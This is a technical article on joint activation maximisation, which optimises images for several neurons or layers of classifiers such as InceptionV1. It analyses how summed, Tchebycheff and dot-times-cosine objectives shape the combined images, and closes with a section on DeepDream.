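# Joint activation maximisation: what images optimised for several neurons or layers show about feature interactions

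## What it means to maximise several activations at once

Joint activation maximisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses two or more parts of a trained network, such as neurons or layers, then starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until those parts all respond strongly at once. The finished image is evidence of how the features that drive those parts combine or conflict. The technique extends activation maximisation, often called feature visualisation, which treats one part at a time.

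### The network and its parts

Much of this work uses one image classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Going deeper with convolutions* as a 22-layer network that takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories. A layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Each of these new numbers is a neuron, and its value on a particular image is its activation.

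Most of the layers are convolutional. Each one moves a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channels. The cube measures 14 by 14 by 512 at the stage that Szegedy and colleagues label 4a and later papers call mixed4a, so this stage has 512 channels of 196 neurons each, or 100,352 neurons. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces each negative sum with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This step keeps the network from collapsing into one large weighted sum of pixels.

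The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the filter widths $k$ and the strides $s$, a stride being the distance a filter moves between one position and the next:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

A neuron in the first layer of InceptionV1 has a receptive field 7 pixels wide. In stage 4a, the 171-pixel width calculated from the filter sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published covers most of the 224-pixel image. The receptive fields of neighbouring neurons there are offset by only 16 pixels, so they almost coincide, although pixels near the centre of a field have more paths to the neuron and affect it more.

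A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle or the texture of fur. A feature may match a single channel or only a combination of channels. Activation space can represent both cases. Each neuron or channel in a layer is one axis, and each input is a point whose coordinates are the activations it causes. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons or channels, and a single channel is the direction along its own axis.

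A feature does not always correspond to a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cars, with wheels low in its field and windows above them. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. This is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. This is possible because a space with $n$ axes has only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. If cars and dogs rarely occur together, a later layer can recover the dog feature accurately. A joint objective can produce an image with the car and dog features both at full strength, on which this recovery would fail.

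One way researchers address superposition is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) presents sparse codes learned from whole layers as a promising alternative to single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated patterns.

### Maximising one activation

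The name "activation maximization" dates from a technical report of June 2009 from the Université de Montréal. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began from the obvious way to study a neuron, which is to search a dataset for the images that excite it most. That leaves the researcher guessing what those images have in common, and which part of each one mattered. So they searched over all possible images instead:

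$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron on image $x$, and $\rho$ fixes the overall magnitude of the pixel values. Without a limit like this, increasing the contrast would often be enough to raise the activation.

Their procedure began with an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. They then moved the whole image a small step along the gradient, rescaled it to the average magnitude of the images in the dataset, and repeated the cycle until the activation had almost stopped rising. Leaving out the rescaling, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write each step as

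$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but training changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Gradient ascent may not reach the highest possible activation. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starting images per neuron, and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each pattern to the other neurons and found that it mostly activated the neuron it was optimised for. Their networks were small, though, and were trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which visualises convolutional classifiers, credits them with gradient ascent in image space.

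On a large classifier, the procedure alone mostly produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network confidently labels "bell pepper" but that looks like fine-grained static to a person. An InceptionV1 input consists of 150,528 numbers, and many tiny changes to them can add up to a strong activation without forming any shape. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that the gradient often has large high-frequency components (rapid changes from one pixel to the next), while natural images consist mainly of low frequencies. The architecture is partly responsible. According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, every pooling step and every convolution with a stride above one creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the effect, which seems closely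 related to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

The remedy is a regulariser, a penalty, constraint or image encoding that keeps the search away from noise. In the simplest form the researcher maximises $a(x) - R(x)$, where $R$ is large for images that look unnatural. *Feature Visualization* sorts the options into three families:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step, and they suppress genuine edges along with the noise.
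- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive such handling can build up.
- Learned priors confine the search to images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate; the results look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which of the two networks a given detail came from.

Researchers usually combine several of these. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert encoded their images as frequencies rather than pixels and ran 2,560 steps. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5 per cent. Those settings also affect the final image, including when it is optimised for several activations at once.

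### From one activation to several

The joint form replaces the single activation with a weighted sum:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big(\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x) - R(x)\Big)$$

The researcher picks the activations $a_i$, from one layer or several, and sets the weights $w_i$. *Feature Visualization I*, an undated web article with working code, gives the version with equal weights and a sum across layers. Software libraries make such sums easy to write. The documentation of Lucent, a library for feature visualisation, adds two channel objectives together "to see the interaction of two neurons", and Xplique's *Feature Visualization* guide builds one objective from a class score, a whole layer and a channel of another layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gradually shifted the weight from one channel to another to produce a series of intermediate images. A joint objective can also be used to get varied pictures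 of a single feature. Nguyen and colleagues list it among the ways to do this, since maximising "bird" with "apron" and then "bird" with "candles" gives two different birds.

When the activations come from the same layer, the weights in their sum define a direction in that layer's activation space, and the sum measures how far the activations extend along it. Maximising two channels of one layer is therefore the same operation as maximising a single feature whose direction lies between the two channels' axes, and the calculation doesn't show whether the network uses that direction as a distinct feature. Activations from different layers don't share an activation space, so their sum can't be interpreted this way.

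Even an objective that seems to have a single target often sums the activations of many neurons. The table gives the neuron counts for stage 4a of InceptionV1 and for the network's 1,000 output categories.

| Objective | What the researcher maximises | Neurons in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel at one position | 1 |
| Channel | One channel, summed or averaged over all positions | 196 |
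| Whole layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in the layer | 100,352 |
| Class score | One output before conversion to a probability | 1 |
| Class probability | One output after conversion | 1,000 |

A channel image is therefore already a joint image of 196 neurons that share a filter. Lucent averages over the positions and *Feature Visualization I* sums over them, so their objectives differ only by a constant factor. Zhu and Cangelosi apply the idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, by pooling one number from every patch's internal description.

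The probability in the last row of the table depends on the scores of all 1,000 categories. The softmax function calculates it by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a category's probability rises when its own score goes up or when the other 999 go down. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert observe that lowering the other scores is often easier, and they got better-looking images by maximising raw scores. Nguyen and colleagues still see a use for the softmax. Maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike, whereas the softmax favours an image that belongs to only one of them. The better objective depends on whether the researcher wants a clear image or one specific to a single category.

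### Two meanings of interaction

The hartebeest and impala scores interact in one sense, because they depend on the same pixels and much of what raises one raises the other. Other pairs conflict. Brightening a pixel may raise one neuron's activation and lower another's, and the ascent then settles on a compromise or sets the pixel to suit one of them. Features can share an image or compete for it in this way without having any connection to each other. *Feature Visualization I* reports an example of sharing in GoogLeNet, where maximising one channel of layer 5a raised the average activation of another channel in that layer almost as high as the target's. Some overlap is hard to avoid when receptive fields are as wide as those computed above.

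The other sense concerns how features affect each other inside the network. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. *Zoom In* reads several such relations directly from the weights of InceptionV1. In that network, simpler curve detectors excite later ones of similar orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation. Applying ReLU to the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs gives something like logic. If the activations $a$ and $b$ of two neurons are each 0 or 1, a later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise, so it responds to the conjunction. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ responds to $a$ only when $b$ is absent.

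A combined image is direct evidence of the first kind of interaction and at best indirect evidence of the second. In InceptionV1, two channels in the output of the same stage do not connect to each other, so neither feeds or suppresses the other. They draw on the same earlier features, and the objective does not include any later neuron that depends on both. When the channels are in different layers, the earlier one may feed the later one while both also compete for pixels.

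The two senses overlap somewhat. *Zoom In* describes separate pathways in InceptionV1 for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each pathway inhibits the other from one layer to the next. If an image optimised for both orientations came out muddled, the conflict would be visible in the pixels but would come partly from those inhibitory weights. To find that out, a researcher has to examine the weights or use attribution, which estimates how much each earlier feature contributed to a later activation on a given image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates this by multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises with it, and says that no attribution method is clearly the right one.

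When a combined image is not a simple blend of the separate images, it is hard to tell what it shows about the network. *Feature Visualization I* gives a typical example from InceptionV3, a deeper successor of InceptionV1. It maximises one channel of layer Mixed 6a together with one channel of the next layer, Mixed 6b, and describes the combination as "far from linear". Eyes that belong to the Mixed 6b channel appear in some areas and are absent from others. The optimisation may have used the pixels in those other areas for different features, or features that serve the earlier channel may inhibit the later one. The ascent may also have stopped at one of many equally good arrangements, in which case another random start could have put the eyes elsewhere.

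## What the mathematics of a summed objective implies

An objective that adds two activations shapes the combined image in ways unrelated to how the network represents the two features. Much of the relevant theory comes from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks by minimising the sum of their errors. The network's weights correspond to the image's pixels in joint activation maximisation, and each task's error corresponds to an activation with its sign reversed. The numerical examples below and the formulas for the attained share are original calculations rather than published results.

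### Summed and separate gradients

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2) = w_1 \nabla_x a_1 + w_2 \nabla_x a_2$$

Adding the activations and computing one gradient therefore changes the image by exactly the same step as computing two gradients and adding them. *Feature Visualization I* considers computing them separately as a possible way to make sure that both features rise. It reports "nearly identical outputs" from the two methods, as the identity predicts. The small remaining differences are probably rounding errors, which can grow over hundreds of steps. Computing the gradients separately does not protect the weaker feature if they are then simply added.

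The code in *Feature Visualization I* minimises the distance between each activation and a large constant, 200, rather than maximising the activation directly. For two features the loss is $(200 - a_1) + (200 - a_2)$. The constants disappear from the gradient, so minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the sum of the activations. A Euclidean distance would instead weight each activation by its distance from the target, which favours the smaller activation. With activations of 5 and 10, though, the weights would be 195 and 190, which are nearly equal. This may be why *Feature Visualization I* found the same patterns with either distance for four single channels.

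Computing the gradients separately makes a difference only if the program changes them before adding them. For example, in an image of two pixels, the gradient of feature 1 might be $(1, 0)$ and the gradient of feature 2 $(-2.4, 1.8)$. The second gradient is three times as long as the first, and the cosine of the angle between them is $-0.8$. They sum to $(-1.4, 1.8)$. A small step in that direction changes each feature in proportion to the dot product of the step and the feature's gradient, so feature 1 falls at a rate of 1.4 while feature 2 rises at 6.6. The objective still increases because it is the total of the two features. If the program first scales both gradients to unit length, they sum to $(0.2, 0.6)$ and both features rise.

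| How the program combines the gradients | Step | Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1.4, 1.8) | −1.4 | +6.6 |
| Each gradient scaled to length 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Conflicting parts removed (PCGrad) | (0.36, 2.28) | +0.36 | +3.24 |
| Shortest weighted average (MGDA) | (0.22, 0.41) | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Adam on the summed gradient, first step | (−1, 1) | −1 | +4.2 |
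| One Adam optimiser per feature, first step | (0, 1) | 0 | +1.8 |

*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys several training methods that bring all gradients to a similar or equal length. The sum of two unit vectors bisects the angle between them, so both features rise unless the gradients are exactly opposite. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, only sometimes has this effect. In this example, limiting each gradient to length 1 gives the same result as scaling, but a limit of 2 gives $(-0.6, 1.2)$, and feature 1 still falls. Clipping the summed gradient shortens the step but doesn't change its direction.

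**Projection.** PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They call two gradients conflicting if the cosine between them is negative, and they then subtract from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2$$

In the example this turns the gradients into $(0.36, 0.48)$ and $(0, 1.8)$. Yu and colleagues consider conflict harmful when it coincides with very unequal gradient lengths and high curvature, because the step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than expected from the gradient. They don't consider conflict harmful in itself, since the averaged gradient still improves the total.

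*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear optimisation objective at each step. This makes its images harder to interpret, because it is hard to say what they maximise, while an image made with a plain sum is at least a local maximum of a known quantity. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex losses, their PCGrad method ends either at the optimum or at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite, which may not be the optimum.

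Opposite gradients are weak evidence that two features are incompatible. At an unconstrained maximum of the sum, $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 = 0$, so the gradients must point in opposite directions unless both are zero. If the image has a fixed overall magnitude, the same holds for the part of each gradient that leaves the magnitude unchanged. Even features that go together well will therefore look opposed by this measure once the ascent has finished. The angle between the gradients is more informative on images that the ascent has not optimised, such as photographs.

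The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses the step that maximises the smallest improvement across the objectives. This step is the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Chen and colleagues note that nearly all such methods need a separate backward pass for every objective and must store all the gradients. This takes a lot of memory when each gradient has an entry for every weight in a large network. A gradient with respect to an image has far fewer entries, so for joint activation maximisation the main burden is running the extra backward passes.

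**Adam and similar optimisers.** Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry, which explains the last two rows of the table. In *AdaTask*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when tasks of different scale share these averages. They trained a small network on two artificial tasks, one with coefficients about ten times as large as the other's. Under equal weighting, the larger task accounted for more than 80 per cent of the accumulated squared updates on nearly every shared parameter. PCGrad did little better, because it removes conflict between the tasks' gradients but not the difference in their lengths. The paper proposes keeping separate averages for each task.

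*Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that Adam divides out the scale of the gradient it receives, so multiplying one task's gradient by 10 has no effect if that task has its own optimiser. A researcher who gives each feature its own Adam optimiser would therefore have to adjust the step sizes, instead of $w_1$ and $w_2$, to change the balance between the features.

The program can also alternate, taking one step for feature 1, then one for feature 2, and so on. If the steps are small, a pair of them is almost the same as one summed step, because the image has barely changed when the second gradient is computed. Pascal, Michiardi and colleagues (2021), in *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks*, compared summed steps, alternating steps with a shared optimiser, and alternating steps with one optimiser per task. On about 1,500 indoor scenes with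 three dissimilar tasks, the first two performed similarly and the third did best. On seven similar street-scene tasks, all three gave very similar results. The separate running averages kept by the per-task optimisers seem to matter more than the alternation, at least when training networks.

### One layer or several

A sum across layers, which does not correspond to a direction in any activation space, brings two further complications.

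An activation's influence on a summed objective depends on its scale. Suppose a channel in one layer can reach an activation of 4 and a channel in another layer can reach 400. In an unweighted sum, the whole range of the first counts for as much as 1 per cent of the range of the second, so the ascent may do little to increase it. The three terms in the example from Xplique's *Feature Visualization* guide have weights of 1, 3 and −5, but the reader can tell little about which term dominates without also knowing how large each activation tends to be. Summing over image positions instead of averaging also changes the balance between layers. In InceptionV1 a channel of stage 4a has 196 positions and a channel of stage 5a has 49, so summing gives the earlier channel four times the relative weight that averaging would.

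A common remedy is to maximise each feature alone, then divide its activation in the sum by the value it reached. *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) scales the activations of pairs of neurons from the same layer this way, and researchers could do the same across layers.

The earlier feature may also be an input to the later one, which further complicates the sum. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps the combinations of neurons that InceptionV1 uses on a million photographs. In its maps, sand and water are distinct concepts in stage 4c, but a single activation in stage 5b seems to fuse them. Adding the stage 4c sand feature to that stage 5b feature would partly count sand twice.

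Let $a$ be an earlier activation and $b = c + 2a$ a later one, where $c$ stands for all the other inputs. The sum $a + b$ is then $c + 3a$, which gives the earlier activation a weight of 3. If the connection is inhibitory, with $b = c - 2a$, the sum is $c - a$. Gradient ascent on this objective suppresses the earlier feature, even though the researcher weighted $a$ and $b$ equally. The feature's absence from the image would then reflect a real inhibitory connection in the network. However, a large difference in scale could produce the same image, so the researcher has to rule that out before drawing that conclusion.

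### What unrelated features score together

The attained share compares the joint score with the sum of the scores that the features reach alone. A share below 1 can arise even when the features do not conflict.

Consider two linear features, $a_1 = u_1 \cdot x$ and $a_2 = u_2 \cdot x$, whose weight vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ have length 1 and meet at an angle $\varphi$. Let the image $x$ also have length 1, as in the original method of Erhan and colleagues with $\rho = 1$. Each feature alone reaches a score of 1, when $x$ equals its weight vector. The joint score is $(u_1 + u_2) \cdot x$, which is highest when $x$ points along $u_1 + u_2$. The best image is therefore an equal blend of the two separate images, rescaled to length 1. Its score is

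$$\|u_1 + u_2\| = \sqrt{2 + 2\cos\varphi} = 2\cos(\varphi/2)$$

and dividing by the separate total of 2 gives an attained share of $\cos(\varphi/2)$. This is 0.87 at 60 degrees, 0.71 at 90 degrees, 0.50 at 120 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees.

Perpendicular features, at 90 degrees to each other, don't interact, since adding some of $u_2$ to an image leaves $a_1$ unchanged. Each has a share of 0.71 only because the two split a fixed amount of contrast. With $n$ perpendicular features the share is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.32 for ten. A share of 0 means the features are truly incompatible. Hamblin and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary "pointy" and "rounded" features that compute $x$ and $-x$, so no image could be both.

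The baseline also depends on the regulariser. Suppose feature 1 uses only the left half of the image, feature 2 uses only the right half, and the only constraint is a limit on each pixel. Each half can then take its best value independently, so the share is 1. With a limit on the whole image's magnitude instead, the share would be 0.71 if the two features' weight vectors have equal length.

If the features use the same pixels and each pixel can range from −1 to 1, the share is

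$$\frac{\sum_j |u_{1j} + u_{2j}|}{\sum_j \left(|u_{1j}| + |u_{2j}|\right)}$$

where $j$ runs over the pixels. Only pixels on which the two weights have opposite signs reduce it. For two filters with many independent, normally distributed weights, it comes to about 0.71 again. Neurons in the middle of InceptionV1 see largely the same pixels, so a baseline of 1 would be too generous for them. Real features are not linear, and the best available baseline is probably the share that many randomly chosen pairs reach with the same regulariser.

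The share can mislead in two more ways. First, if the separate maxima are 400 and 4, an image that omits the weaker feature entirely still has a share of 0.99. Dividing each activation by its own maximum fixes this. Second, activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so an image made for one feature alone always reaches at least half of the rescaled total. The best possible share therefore cannot fall below 0.5, however badly the features conflict. A share near 0.5 could mean that both features are half present or that one is missing, and only the individual activations distinguish the two cases.

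### When a sum drops a feature

Whether the best image keeps both features depends on the shape of the trade-off between them. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two activations, each divided by its separate maximum, and suppose that the best attainable combinations satisfy

$$y_1^p + y_2^p = 1$$

Large values of $p$ describe features that hardly limit each other, as in the example with separate halves of the image. The perpendicular linear features above correspond to $p = 2$. When $p$ is below 1, the curve bends inwards towards zero, and activating one feature even slightly greatly reduces how strongly the other can be activated.

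| $p$ | Each activation at the balanced point | Balanced total | Total with one feature alone | What an equal sum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | The balanced point |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | Any split, since all tie |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | One feature alone |

At $p = 1$ every point on the curve gives the same sum, so the random start and the regulariser determine what the image contains. At $p = 0.5$ the balanced point, with each feature at a quarter of its maximum, gives the lowest sum on the curve, so the ascent drops one feature. Maximising the sum will never produce the balanced combination, even though it exists. An image that shows only one of the two features is therefore not evidence that the network cannot respond to both at once. Hamblin and colleagues measured curves of this kind for pairs of neurons in InceptionV1.

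Changing the weights doesn't help, because for $p = 0.5$ every choice of $w_1$ and $w_2$ puts the maximum at one end of the curve. The image switches from one feature to the other at the point where the weights are equal. This is an example of a well-known result in multi-objective optimisation about the Pareto front, which is the set of solutions where one objective can't be improved without worsening another. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, state that a weighted sum misses every solution on the non-convex parts of the front.

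Non-convex fronts appear even in very simple systems. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear networks that have fewer hidden units than tasks. In its example with three tasks and one hidden unit, the attainable results form four curved surfaces. The most balanced solution lies in a valley where three of these surfaces meet, and no set of weights reaches it. With at least as many hidden units as tasks, every task can reach its own optimum whatever the weights. Hu and colleagues propose randomisation as a way around the limit. For images, this would mean sometimes showing one picture and sometimes another, which defeats the purpose of a combined image.

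It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Lin and colleagues acknowledge several studies in which elaborate gradient methods did not do significantly better than well-tuned, or even random, weights. But those studies measured the average quality of trained networks. Research on feature pairs depends on the balance within each pair, which a weighted sum can fail to achieve without any warning.

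The ascent can also lose a feature if the objective uses activations after the ReLU. A feature that starts at zero may then have a gradient of zero, so the gradient of the sum contains no information about how to raise it. *Feature Visualization I* attributes its plain grey images for some channels to a lack of gradient. In a joint objective, this failure would be harder to notice because the other feature would fill the image.

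### Objectives that keep both features

One alternative is to maximise the smaller of the two rescaled activations:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \min(y_1, y_2)$$

This selects the balanced point on every curve in the table, including the one at $p = 0.5$. It is a case of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value. Lin and colleagues cite a theorem that this scalarisation can reach every point on the Pareto front with suitable weights.

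Its disadvantage is that the gradient comes only from the feature that is currently behind. The ascent can push one feature up until the other falls behind, then switch, and go back and forth. For convex problems, Lin and colleagues give the number of steps needed to get within an error $\epsilon$ as of the order of $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth objective. They therefore replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. For two features with equal priority, it amounts to minimising

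$$\mu \log\left(e^{(1-y_1)/\mu} + e^{(1-y_2)/\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ controls the smoothness. The lagging feature then receives most of the weight rather than all of it. If feature 1 is at 0.8 and feature 2 at 0.4, and $\mu$ is 0.1, feature 2 gets 98 per cent. A lagging feature with a zero gradient would still bring the ascent nearly to a halt, so it is safer to use activations from before the ReLU.

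Research on feature visualisation mostly uses a different remedy, the dot-times-cosine objective. *Activation Atlases* introduces it as a "slightly non-standard objective" that places more emphasis on angle:

$$C = \frac{(y \cdot h)^{n+1}}{(\|y\|\,\|h\|)^{n}}$$

Here $y$ is the vector of activations and $h$ is the target direction. If $h$ has length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, this equals $\|y\| \cos^{n+1}\theta$. Hamblin and colleagues write the exponent as $p$ and set it to 4. The researcher chooses this exponent, and it is unrelated to the $p$ of the trade-off curve, which is a property of the features.

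Both factors are necessary. With the dot product alone ($n = 0$), the objective is a weighted sum and drops features as described above. The cosine alone does not depend on magnitude, and as Hamblin and colleagues note, an image could satisfy it while barely activating either feature.

On the curve with $p = 0.5$ and a target that asks for both features equally, the balanced point has length 0.35 and a cosine of 1, so it scores 0.35 for any exponent. An image of one feature alone has length 1 and a cosine of 0.71. It scores 0.71 with the plain dot product and 0.18 with $n = 4$, so the larger exponent reverses the result. At $n = 2$, the default power of the cosine in Xplique, the two images tie exactly. In general, the balanced image beats the single-feature image when

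$$n > \frac{2}{p} - 2$$

An exponent of 4 is therefore enough only if the trade-off has $p$ above one third. Even then, the single-feature image can remain a local maximum where the ascent gets stuck. The exponent should also be even. With $n = 1$ the numerator is a square, so an image that drives both features strongly negative scores as high as one that drives both strongly positive.

The objective's meaning also depends on what $y$ contains. In *Activation Atlases*, $y$ holds all the channels at one position, perhaps 512 of them, and any activity outside the target direction lowers the cosine. In the work of Hamblin and colleagues, $y$ holds only two neurons, so activity in the rest of the layer doesn't affect the objective. The first version favours an image that contains the combination and little else, while the second only tests whether the combination is possible.

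### Why a nonlinear image does not imply a nonlinear representation

*Feature Visualization I* uses "far from linear" to describe its combined image. The objective is linear in the activations, but the step from the objective to the image that maximises it is not, because the image that maximises a sum of activations is generally not the sum of the images that maximise each one.

A joint image can be a patchwork, with one feature visible in one area and absent from the next, even if every feature is linear in the pixels and the only nonlinearity is the limit on pixel values. Take an image of two pixels, each limited to values between −1 and 1, and let feature 1 have the weights $(3, 1)$ and feature 2 the weights $(-1, -3)$. The best image for feature 1 is $(1, 1)$ and the best for feature 2 is $(-1, -1)$. The weights add up to $(2, -2)$, so the best joint image is $(1, -1)$, not the uniform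 grey that averaging the two images would give. Its first pixel matches the best image for feature 1, its second matches the best image for feature 2, and each feature reaches half of its maximum.

Real features are nonlinear functions of the pixels, which adds another source of irregularity. Suppose two features respond to the tilt of a line, each with a Gaussian curve of the same height and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the peaks are no more than $2\sigma$ apart, the sum of the curves has a single peak midway between them, and the joint image shows a line at an intermediate tilt. If they are further apart, the sum has two peaks, and the ascent ends near one of the original tilts, depending on the starting image. The joint images can differ in this way even if a later layer adds the two activations identically in both cases.

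The method of ascent also affects the outcome. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explain in *Feature Visualization* that encoding an image as frequencies leaves the optima in place but changes how large a region of starting points leads to each one, and so which one the ascent finds. Two researchers with the same network and objective can therefore get different combinations because they encoded the image differently.

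Some measurements suggest that much of the irregularity arises close to the pixels. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) multiplied each activation in a layer by the gradient of a class score with respect to that activation, then summed these attributions. In a fully linear network without constant terms, the sum would equal the score. They compared the sum with the score in several networks, for 20 classes on all the validation images of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which InceptionV1 was trained. The correlation was close to perfect for most layers but drastically worse when they used pixels instead of a layer's activations.

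That result is limited evidence that the layers are linear, because a nonlinear neuron can pass the same test. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ is nonlinear, since $b$ can switch it off. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the products of gradient and input are 3 and −1, which add up to its output of 2. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the gradient and the output are both zero. The test shows that contributions add up on each image, but their weights may differ between images.

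A joint image also cannot show how later layers combine the chosen features, because the objective includes no later neurons. Suppose two networks are identical up to and including the layer that contains both features. In one network the next layer adds the features, while in the other it contains a neuron that responds only when both are present. Optimisation from the same starting image with the same settings produces the same picture in both networks.

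## Pictures made from combined objectives

Most of the joint images that researchers published between 2015 and 2021 are demonstrations. The researchers chose a few activations or a whole layer, optimised an image for them and showed the result. These images show that optimisation can produce a certain kind of combination, but they seldom come with the measurements needed to explain it.

### DeepDream

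The best-known joint images came from Google in June 2015. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from a photograph instead of noise, picked one layer of a trained network, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had already detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the first steps made it more birdlike. That raised the bird-related activations, so the next steps pushed harder in the same direction, until a detailed bird appeared.

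Lower layers produced strokes and ornamental patterns, and higher layers produced whole objects. Towers and pagodas appeared along horizons, and birds and insects appeared in leaves. The network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals, and some clouds turned into hybrids with labels such as "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code as *DeepDream*, which became the usual name for the technique.

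The notebook with that code, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, maximises the L2 norm of a layer's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ascent moves in the same direction if it maximises half the sum of the squares instead:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2 \qquad\qquad \nabla_x F = \sum_i a_i\,\nabla_x a_i$$

In a plain sum of activations, every neuron's gradient has a weight of 1. Here the weight is the neuron's current activation. The code does this in a single line, which sets the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the layer's activations.

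Because of this weighting, squaring amplifies what is already present. Suppose two neurons start at activations of 4 and 1, use different pixels, and respond linearly with gradients of length 1. With a step size of 0.1, ten steps on the plain sum add 1 to each, giving 5 and 2. Ten steps on the squared objective multiply each by 2.6, giving 10.4 and 2.6, so the gap grows from 3 to 7.8. A neuron at zero gets no weight and stays at zero until changes made for other neurons happen to activate it.

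Squaring the activations also makes the ascent more likely to drop a feature. On the trade-off curve $y_1^p + y_2^p = 1$, a plain sum is highest with a single feature only when $p$ is below 1, but a sum of squares is highest with a single feature whenever $p$ is below 2. That range includes many pairs that could share an image quite well. At $p = 1.5$, for example, activating both features equally gives a plain sum of 1.26 but a sum of squares of 0.79, while either feature alone gives 1 on both measures. Because the objective covers every position in the layer, different features can dominate different parts of the picture. That may be how a pig's head ended up next to a snail's shell, and it would not require any link between pig and snail features inside the network.

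Later versions combined several layers. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016) used four layers of InceptionV3 (mixed4 to mixed7) and weighted their average squared activations by 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. According to the code comments, the reader can change these weights "to obtain new visual effects", so they were chosen for appearance rather than to test a hypothesis. In the first 20 steps, the weighted total rose from 0.45 to 5.69. The program prints only the total, so it is unclear whether one layer accounted for nearly all of the increase.

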